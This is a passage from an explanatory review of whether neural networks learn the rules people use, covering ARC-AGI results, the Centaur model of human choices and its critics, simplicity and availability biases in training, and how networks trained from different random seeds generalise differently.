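Beger, Yi and Mitchell describe ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. How AI systems compare with people on it depends on who was tested. Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual ARC competition. A larger study put the average person at 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

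ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on it in May 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It had scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. With that software and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

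There is much less evidence about the rules behind these scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff read 160 replays with the models' reasoning. Among other failures, they found that a model could correctly identify an action's local effect but misunderstand how the whole game worked. Astra's notes contained compact rules and plans that referred to some objects by colour number, which is harmless when the number serves as a name but not when it is treated as a size. But ARC Prize published only selected examples of the notes, and the testers cannot see the reasoning preserved in the 99.9 per cent runs.

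No study seems to have classified the rules behind the 2026 scores and compared them with people's, as Beger and colleagues did for o3. Astra's results show that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, which makes it hard to argue that current models only repeat puzzles they have seen. But the results don't show how often Astra uses the rules a person would have found.

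## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

Centaur's developers trained it to give the same answers people gave, including their mistakes, whereas a model solving a grid puzzle has to find the right answer. They present it as a tool for planning experiments and as a step towards a general theory of the mind, two uses that need separate evidence.

### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

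In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset they had assembled from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and some are about memory.

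The researchers rewrote every experiment as text by hand. Each prompt contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions and what the person saw, chose and found out on each trial. In a gardening task, for example, the text for each trial describes a tree's leaves and branches, the button the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and the resulting points. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training error, so Centaur learned to predict the choices and not the text around them.

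The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer, made by multiplying two thin tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while two tables of 1,000 by 8 have 16,000 numbers in total. The corrections came to 0.15 per cent of Llama's size, and training them took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### Scoring a prediction

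Centaur gives each possible choice a probability. Its score on a trial is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone chooses between slot machines A and B three times:

| Person's choice | Model's probability for A | Probability of the actual choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
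| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The average is 0.61, slightly better than the 0.69 that a model would get by always giving each machine a probability of 0.5. Confident errors score much worse. If the model had given the third choice a probability of 0.01, that trial would have scored 4.61.

Even an ideal model can't reach a score of zero if people's choices are partly random. If someone picks A on a random 80 per cent of trials, the best possible model gives A a probability of 0.8 every time and scores 0.50 on average. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

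### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. They compared it with the original Llama model, without fine-tuning, and with cognitive models, which are equations that psychologists write for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
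|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Fine-tuning raised the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the actual choice from about 0.56 to 0.64, a consistent but modest improvement.

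Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison with Centaur put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately, to capture, for example, how quickly that person learns from rewards. Binz and colleagues used one set of parameter values for everyone, whereas Centaur could infer a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the prompt. The comparison is a fair test of how well the models predict new people, but it probably understates what the cognitive models can do.

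Some of the new tasks were closer to the training data than others. One test changed the cover story of the two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which second choice they get. Psych-101 included a version with spaceships that travel to planets, and the new version used magic carpets instead. Another test added a third slot machine to a two-machine task, though Psych-101 also had tasks with more than three. The cognitive model, with values fitted to the two-machine task, did little better on three machines than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

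The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data, because the researchers had left all such studies out of Psych-101. Centaur did better than Llama, but its score corresponds to assigning a typical probability of only about 0.19 to the answer a person gave. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six further experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

### The claim about brain activity

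Binz and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a separate formula to predict the scan from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a held-out part of the session. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did.

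In a second test, the researchers used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (a perfect correlation is 1), and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer. They mainly wanted to check that fine-tuning had not damaged Centaur's match with the brain in an unrelated setting, and the result supports that more modest claim.

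Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that both the brain and Centaur must carry information about the task, so one can help predict the other even if they work differently. Fitting a new formula for every person and brain region makes the link even less direct. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that models without this fine-tuning match brain scans similarly well. The scans therefore show that Centaur's activations contain task-relevant information, but not that Centaur processes it as a brain does.

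### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

The scores above all depend on giving Centaur a real participant's earlier choices. To replace participants, Centaur has to make every choice itself, and each choice becomes part of the prompt for the next.

A model that accurately predicts a participant's next choice may not behave like the participant when it plays alone. Suppose slot machine A pays better than B for 50 trials, then B pays better for the next 50, and a participant chooses A 50 times and then B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice will be right on 98 of the last 99 trials. But if the model plays alone, it will repeat its own first choice on every trial and never switch machines.

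Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in this harder setting. In the horizon task, people sample two slot machines four times as instructed and then have either one or six free choices. With six, they have more reason to explore. Centaur's simulated sessions earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored a similar amount. The researchers counted the two averages as equivalent because the difference was reliably within 3 points, a lenient margin that is slightly wider than the standard deviation of people's scores (2.90). In the two-step task, Centaur also reproduced the range of strategies found among participants, not just the average.

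Namazova and colleagues got worse results. On the horizon task, Centaur predicted real participants' choices about as well as a cognitive model did. But when it played alone, the number of free choices did not affect it as it affects people, and its choices did not improve over the six trials as people's do. The researchers used the original prompts, so different wording can't explain why one team found humanlike exploration and the other did not. Nor can the fact that an average score can hide a different sequence of choices. Applying both teams' measures to the same simulated sessions would help explain the disagreement.

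Their second task used two slot machines that paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, with the rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices but worse at switching machines when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model instead of people, which weakens this comparison. But people normally switch within several trials, so the runs without any switch are clearly unlike human behaviour.

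The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

One likely reason for the gap is that small errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output, as they did in the predicted orbits of planets. In ordinary testing, Centaur predicts each choice from the participant's real earlier choices, so its own errors don't carry over from one trial to the next.

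### 256 digits and one millisecond

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Cathleen O'Grady reported two of their findings in the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly remember about seven. Bowers and colleagues could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond in a test of reaction time.

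The reaction time is the weaker evidence. Psych-101 records response times as text, such as a button press "in 753.0ms", and Orr and colleagues note that any time Centaur gives is its next predicted token. A time of 1 millisecond shows that nothing in the model limits this number. But Bowers and colleagues describe some of their instructions as absurd, and failing under an absurd instruction is weak evidence about how Centaur behaves in ordinary experiments.

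People tend to take longer over uncertain choices, so Binz and colleagues also used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to predict nearly 4 million real response times. A statistical model based on Centaur accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for one based on Llama and 77 per cent for one based on the cognitive models. These figures include variation that the statistical models attribute to differences between groups in the data, so Centaur doesn't account for the full 87 per cent. Centaur could still help predict which choices people make slowly, even if the response times it writes out are meaningless.

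Centaur's recall of digits is a more serious problem. The whole list stays in the prompt, and attention can copy from any part of it, so Centaur has no need to forget. Orr and colleagues compare the prompt to an unlimited external memory. Someone planning a memory experiment needs to know at what list length people start to fail, and Centaur's prediction could be badly wrong. It would help to know whether Centaur forgets as people do when lists are no longer than those in its training data, and differs from them only on longer lists.

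Orr and colleagues also point out that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text versions of the experiments. The original participants might have seen coloured shapes and pressed buttons under time pressure, while Centaur was given a written description. The grid puzzles had the same problem, because people saw colours while the models were given numbers.

### Prompts with missing or false instructions

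If Centaur predicts choices by following the task, taking away the task should ruin its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks for which Centaur had predicted people best. They altered the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of every trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at the marker that precedes each choice, whatever else the text said.
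- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false instruction. It beat Llama, which had the intact prompts, on two. With only the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks. But it always did best with the intact prompt, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed.

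They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The first two tests don't fully support this, because the trial descriptions often reveal the task. In the gardening task, the descriptions include how many points a tree earned or would have earned, which might be enough for a person to work out the goal. The false instruction test is also weak evidence, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the prompt shows that participant repeatedly choosing something other than J. Someone asked to guess the next choice would sensibly expect the participant to keep ignoring the instruction.

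Centaur's success on two tasks when given only the sequence of choices is stronger evidence, because the sequence contains neither the goal nor the outcomes. It shows that patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, can be enough to beat a cognitive model that has the full information. Xie and Zhu (2025) had raised the same concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and also found that Centaur could predict choices well from the choice history in some tasks.

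Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Press coverage simplified the result. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the false instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Ding told Live Science that the study was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

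### Which parts of the prompt carry the prediction

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments, a much broader test. They did not use Centaur itself, but eight smaller models that they had fine-tuned on Psych-101 in a similar way. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

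R = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) / (ln k − score with the original prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score from guessing. If a model scores 0.44 on a two-choice task and 0.48 when the instructions are removed, then R = (0.693 − 0.48) / (0.693 − 0.44) = 0.84, so it has kept 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing. A negative R means the model does worse than guessing, because it gives low probabilities to the choices people make.

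| What the prompt contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Trial descriptions with vague wording, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| The history of choices | −0.26 |

The last two prompts also kept a minimal statement of the available options. Hiding what participants had seen and what feedback they had received caused about three quarters of the total loss, while removing the instructions caused only an eighth. These models therefore did not rely only on the choice history or on the layout of the text. The small loss from removing the instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's result. Oh and Gobet also found that the history was enough for good predictions on the two tasks with sequential choices that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

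The experiment shows what the trained models depend on, which is slightly different from how much information the choices contain. The vague prompts looked unlike anything in training, so some of the drop in performance may have come from the odd wording. A model trained only on choice histories might predict considerably better from them.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. Shuffling barely affected the predictions when people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, where order should not matter. It did change the predictions when each offer of money depended on the previous answer, so the models had apparently learned when order was informative.

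None of this shows that these models understand instructions. A model that was trained on an experiment can recognise it from the wording of the trials and may hardly need the instructions. A better test would be to change an instruction in a way that changes what people do, such as asking them to pick the worst option, and check whether the model's predictions change too.

### What a larger model adds

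To find out whether a model needs 70 billion weights for this, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen smaller models, which had 135 million to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on new participants from Psych-101 and on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger collection by Binz and colleagues. The first three rows of the table cover the eight models used in the prompt tests.

| | New people, known experiments | New experiments |
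|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Gain from a Qwen3 model ten times larger | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from a Llama 3 model ten times larger | 0.026 | 0.172 |
| Best score without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Model size mattered a great deal in new experiments but hardly at all in known ones. In known experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of Centaur when it was given larger corrections to its layers. In new experiments, most of the fine-tuned models did worse than an ordinary language model with 14 billion weights. Binz and colleagues had also found that an 8-billion-weight version of Centaur did less well in new experiments than the full model.

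A small model is reasonable to use for predicting new participants' choices in a familiar task, but its score there doesn't show how well it will do on an unfamiliar one.

Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. If a cognitive model predicts behaviour much worse than the network does, it is missing something. A cognitive model that matches the network may still be incomplete, because the network's score shows only that behaviour is at least that predictable, and a better model might find patterns that the network missed.

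### From prediction to explanation

Da Pelo and colleagues call it an ascription fallacy to treat humanlike output as proof of a humanlike mechanism. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, so we would expect it to match them closely whatever rule it learned. The researchers also tested other language models on the two-step task, giving them documents about how the task works instead of training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, which makes it harder to argue that Centaur's success on that task shows it is especially like the human mind.

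Orr and colleagues have a different objection, that Centaur rules out too few possible results to be a theory. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists to be easier to remember than shorter ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict such data if people produced it. If its predictions had failed, psychologists would not have known whether the cause was the training data, the transformer or some of its 70 billion weights, so they would have learned little about the mind.

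Binz partly accepts this. When Zimmer (2025) asked him in *The New York Times* whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes Centaur can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The Centaur team does not seem to have published a formal reply to its critics, and did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before its article appeared.

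The original study includes an example of how prediction could help with explanation. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave these choices to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned the rule into equations and compared its fit with Centaur's using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better.

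They then looked at ten choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the rule had. In all ten, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting good ratings and trusting the better experts. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

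The explanation is the formula, which a psychologist can read and test. Centaur's predictions showed where the first rule failed. The researchers seem to have tested the formula on the same participants whose choices suggested it, so it still needs testing on new people. But the method uses only Centaur's predictions, so it works even if Centaur reaches them by a non-human rule.

### What Centaur can be trusted to predict

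Good evidence shows that Centaur can predict a new participant's next choice in an experiment like those in Psych-101, given the participant's earlier choices. Its predictions for new experiments are promising but less certain, and a researcher should check them against a small sample of real participants before relying on them. Its simulated sessions are not yet a safe substitute for data from people, because they can miss the effect an experiment was designed to measure. Centaur is also a poor guide to the limits of human memory.

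Little evidence so far supports Centaur as an explanation of how people choose. Better evidence would come from comparing the steps that the model and people take to reach a choice.

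## What the cases share, where they differ and why networks learn such rules

The table below compares the seven cases. Addition and sequence prediction have two rows each because networks learned very different rules in different versions of the task.

| Case | Intended rule | Learned rule | Rules agree on | Rules part on | Exact or partial | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Recognise the object's shape | Small parts, surface patterns and invisible patterns, in varying mixtures | Ordinary photographs | Shuffled, repainted or subtly altered pictures | Partial | Behaviour |
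| Addition with wrap-around | Add, then subtract the modulus if necessary | Turn numbers into angles and combine them | Every sum | Nothing | Exact | Behaviour and mechanism |
| Addition in language models | Add column by column | Combine rough size, last digit and other partial results | Most small sums | Sums where the partial results favour a wrong number | Partial | Behaviour and mechanism, with one step unclear |
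| Orbits | Newton's laws | Fit an ellipse to past positions (in one small study) | One planet around a sun | Systems with a third heavy body | Exact for one planet | Ellipse readable inside the network, but its use untested |
| Othello | Update the board, then check each move | Many local rules about discs and moves | Nearly all positions | Positions where local rules give wrong results | Probably partial | Behaviour and part of the mechanism |
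| Go | Count a group's liberties | Unknown, but it overrates groups that form loops | Ordinary games | Large loops | Partial | Behaviour |
| Sentence pairs | Work out who did what | Accept a sentence if its words all appear in the other one | Most training pairs | Same words, different meaning | Partial | Behaviour |
| Grid puzzles | Find the abstract idea | Sometimes a rule about colour codes or cell counts | The examples, and often the test grid | Grids where the codes mislead | Partial | Stated rules, checked against answers |
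| Centaur | Choose as people do | Unknown | The next choice in familiar experiments | Long lists of digits, and some whole sessions | Unknown | Behaviour |

### Exact procedures and partial rules

The network that adds by combining angles makes no mistakes, so testing its answers could not have revealed its method. It can be used to do addition, but it is a poor model of how people add.

Most of the other rules work on only some inputs, and where they fail affects how well an ordinary test predicts performance. GPT-J gets sums wrong throughout the range it was tested on, so an ordinary test with enough sums gives a fair estimate of its accuracy. KataGo and BERT fail mainly on kinds of input that are rare in ordinary games and training data, so their ordinary scores barely reflect the problem. A low score with scattered errors can be a better guide to future performance than a high score with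 errors concentrated on certain kinds of input.

The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. For addition and Othello, researchers have changed a network's internal values and seen its answers change. For Go and sentence pairs, the "learned rule" only describes the network's answers, which more than one mechanism could produce. For addition, orbits and Othello, the networks are compared with a textbook rule rather than with measured human behaviour.

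### A preference for simple cues

When several rules fit the training data, networks tend to learn a simple one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue that consists of a single number as simpler the fewer cuts along the number line it takes to separate the classes. If high numbers always mean class A and low ones class B, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate along the line as A, B, A, B, A, it takes four.

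Networks were trained on data with one simple cue, which separates the classes with a single cut, and many complex cues, which each need four cuts. Every cue identified the class perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex cues did not change the networks' answers, while scrambling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. This happened even when there were 249 complex cues.

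In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4 per cent of the time when it had only the photograph to go on.

In another experiment, the simple cue was right only 95 per cent of the time, while each of the complex cues was always right. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and scored 100 per cent. Networks trained with it scored about 95 per cent on new examples, and about 50 per cent when the simple cue was scrambled. They scored 98 per cent or more on the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of those where the simple cue was wrong. This result is stronger than the one with stars and moons, where position and shape worked equally well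 on the training data, because here the networks missed a rule that would have scored better even on in-distribution data.

A likely reason networks learn such rules is that training changes the weights in response to errors. Once a simple cue has removed most of the errors, few are left to drive further learning. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The weights on the simple cue grew large, while those on a more complex cue barely changed.

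The clearest demonstrations use partly artificial data because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. For example, nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise an ear. A person shown the digits and vehicles would probably also go by the digit, so preferring simple cues does not by itself make a network unlike people.

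### Cues that are easy to extract

A cue that predicts the right label can still be hard for a network to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

In one experiment, researchers built artificial data with two cues and made one more available by multiplying it by a constant. This scaling adds no information, so an ideal classifier would ignore it. When a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time was 64 times larger than one that was right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied on the larger cue more than an ideal classifier would, and this bias was generally stronger in deeper networks. With a large enough difference in size, networks could prefer the less reliable cue outright.

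Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer, whose units turn negative inputs into zero. It is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the constant that multiplies the cue and μ increases with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a μ of about 0.25. The weaker cue therefore wins once it is a little over five times larger. A purely linear network has no such bias. The derivation uses several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias in a trained network but not a reliable estimate of its size.

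In pictures, size can mean area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and the colour of each indicated the class. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on it, even when the square's colour was the more reliable guide. This may explain part of the dispute over texture. Networks classified by texture more often when it covered the whole background than when it covered only the object, and Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which fading the background texture made networks classify more by shape.

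Availability is harder to measure in a real dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises as a cue correlates more closely with the right label, so availability and correlation are not easy to separate. The measure can also miss a second shortcut if the network learns it later than the first.

Availability probably explains more of the difference between networks and people than simplicity does, because availability depends on the learner. A person's visual system already picks out whole objects and their outlines before an experiment begins. An untrained network starts with pixels, from which a large patch of colour is easy to extract. This would fit the experiments on feature blindness, where ResNet-50 readily learned from the location of a patch and people did not.

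### What training rewards

Training scores only a network's answers, not how it reaches them. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that systems as different as language models and game-playing programs learn in broadly this way, by comparing their current output with a target. If two rules give the same outputs, the comparison can't favour the human one.

The training target can still affect which rule a network learns. Language models learn to predict text, and GPT-4 was much better at decoding messages when the answer was a probable sentence. The o1 preview, which was trained further with rewards for correct reasoning, did far better than GPT-4 on rare tasks but was still much worse at decoding improbable messages than probable ones. The two models also differ in other ways, including the written steps that o1 produces, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the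 new objective.

A more direct way to change a network's preferences is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems instead of one large task. In an example from Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, the network learns new object categories in each problem from a few labelled pictures, then classifies new pictures. If shape defines the categories in every problem, the network should come to favour shape when it learns new ones, and the same should hold for colour.

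Griffiths and colleagues cite networks trained in this way that generalise much more like people and even reproduce some of the ways people depart from strict rules. But the designers have to know which preference they want and build it into the practice problems. These results show that a network can acquire a human inductive bias, but not that ordinary training would have given it one.

Training a model directly on human choices, as Centaur's developers did, removes the conflict between being right and being humanlike, but still leaves open how the model arrives at a choice.

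### Input format and architecture

The form of the input affects which cues a network can use. For example, GPT-5.2 did worse on grid puzzles when symbols other than digits stood for the colours. The network that predicted orbits had to learn which coordinates were close together before it could use distance.

Architecture also affects which rule a network learns. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention learned different ways to add on a circle. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, replacing linear units with non-linear ones increased the bias towards available cues, even with the same data and starting weights. Nearly every useful deep network has non-linear units, so developers can't avoid this bias by removing them.

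Other changes of architecture make less difference than one might hope. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove its weakness. *SSA* (2025) tested transformers that had to work out a linear function from a few examples in the prompt. Full transformers and versions with only attention layers both did well on functions like those in training, but made much larger errors on functions drawn from a wider range. Knowing that a network is a transformer therefore does little to help us predict whether it will generalise as people do.

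### Equal scores from different rules

Two networks with the same architecture can learn different rules even when trained on the same data with the same objective. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on in-distribution data.

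They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
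| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Both tests used the same photographs, so a smaller test set can't explain the extra variation. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on distorted ones. But scores varied much less on brightness changes and on ObjectNet, so the seed matters a great deal for some new inputs and hardly at all for others.

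D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where the data leave the choice of rule open from cases where the data favor the wrong cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous. A network that uses the marks can score better than one that looks only at the skin, so training on such pictures pushes every copy of the network toward using the ink. When the data leave the choice open, some copies may learn a better rule than others, but the ordinary test can't identify them.

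In one language example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same sentence pairs. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary pairs, but from 0 to 66.2 per cent on the HANS pairs that swapped subject and object. The BERT in the original HANS study got none of the swapped pairs right, which was true of that network but not of BERT in general.

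The copies seem to have learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that copies that did well on such pairs and copies that did badly lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

Some differences between copies reflect chance rather than different rules. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15 per cent of copies that did best on one set of test items were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on a second set, so most of their advantage on the first set was luck with the items. For the larger version, more of the advantage carried over to the second set.

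Recent work finds the same unevenness elsewhere. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared copies of a network trained from different seeds, measuring how often one could prove that a small change to an image would not alter a copy's answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the copies' results on two test sets was at least 96.6 per cent, but for images of frost on Mars it fell as low as 31.1 per cent. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to argue that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

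### Where networks learn as people do

People, like networks, prefer simple rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in their wings, body pattern and antennae. One of these features gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small network for each participant on that person's exact sequence of 240 trials.

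When the bugs came in random order, both people and networks learned the rule before the exceptions. In the first 48 trials, people got only 44 per cent of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, as we would expect if they were applying the rule to them. The networks' accuracy on exceptions fell equally low. The researchers also increased or decreased the share of exceptions during training. The table shows what percentage of learners had mastered both the rule and its exceptions by the end, and what percentage used only the rule.

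| Exceptions during training | People, both | Networks, both | People, rule only | Networks, rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became more common | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Stayed equally common | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Became less common | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The match arises partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to fit people's accuracy. But introducing exceptions gradually helped the networks learn them in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried.

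A second experiment, with 1,027 people, kept the same learning rate and noise. Learners first practised a rule that used either one feature or two. The researchers predicted that gradual exceptions would help more after practice with one feature, because those learners would have more to unlearn. The prediction held for both people and networks. In the networks, the gain in accuracy on exceptions was 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and 1.8 after two-feature practice. Rubruck and colleagues explain that a feature the network has learned to ignore produces almost no activity, so later errors barely change its weights. They could not observe the equivalent process in people, but people's reaction times were consistent with this explanation.

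The networks received each bug as three numbers, one for each feature that people were meant to notice. Unlike networks that classify photographs, they could not have learned from a patch of pixels that people ignore. The study therefore supports the idea that people and networks both tend to learn simple rules, but it doesn't show that the same rules would be simple for both if both started from the pictures.

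*Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, published in 2024, compared how people and networks learn from images, matching them on starting point, training images and feedback. The networks needed no more data than people did, and sometimes less. But what they learned was at first specific to the training images, and only later could they apply it to new ones, whereas people could do so immediately. The network that learned modular addition had the same kind of lag, but a much longer one.

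These results don't conflict, because they measure different things. The bug task had only eight pictures, and learners saw all of them during training. The task could therefore show the order in which learners picked up the rule and the exceptions, but not whether they could apply what they learned to a new bug.

Griffiths and colleagues argue more broadly that networks and people are similar. People can combine familiar ideas in new ways and produce sentences nobody has said before, which psychologists have long taken as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. Networks now do these things too. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. People are also less rule-like than those psychologists assumed. Like language models, they judge logical arguments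 less accurately when logic conflicts with their knowledge of the world.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities are no longer good evidence that the human mind works with symbols internally, since a network can have them without being built to work with symbols. They do not claim that networks think as people do, and by the same reasoning, the abilities are not good evidence that a network works as the mind does. They acknowledge that clear gaps remain between networks and people. Language models learn from trillions of words, while people learn from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, which suggests that they have different inductive biases. The networks also learned from language, code and mathematics, which are already full of symbolic structure.

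### What predicts agreement

The experiments suggest that a network is more likely to follow a human rule when it receives the features that people use and its training contains enough examples on which other rules fail. The bug task met both conditions. Photographs contain many features that people ignore, and word overlap gave the wrong answer on very few of the training sentence pairs. Adding examples on which the network's rule fails helps, but it may only teach the network another partial rule, as happened with BERT and KataGo.

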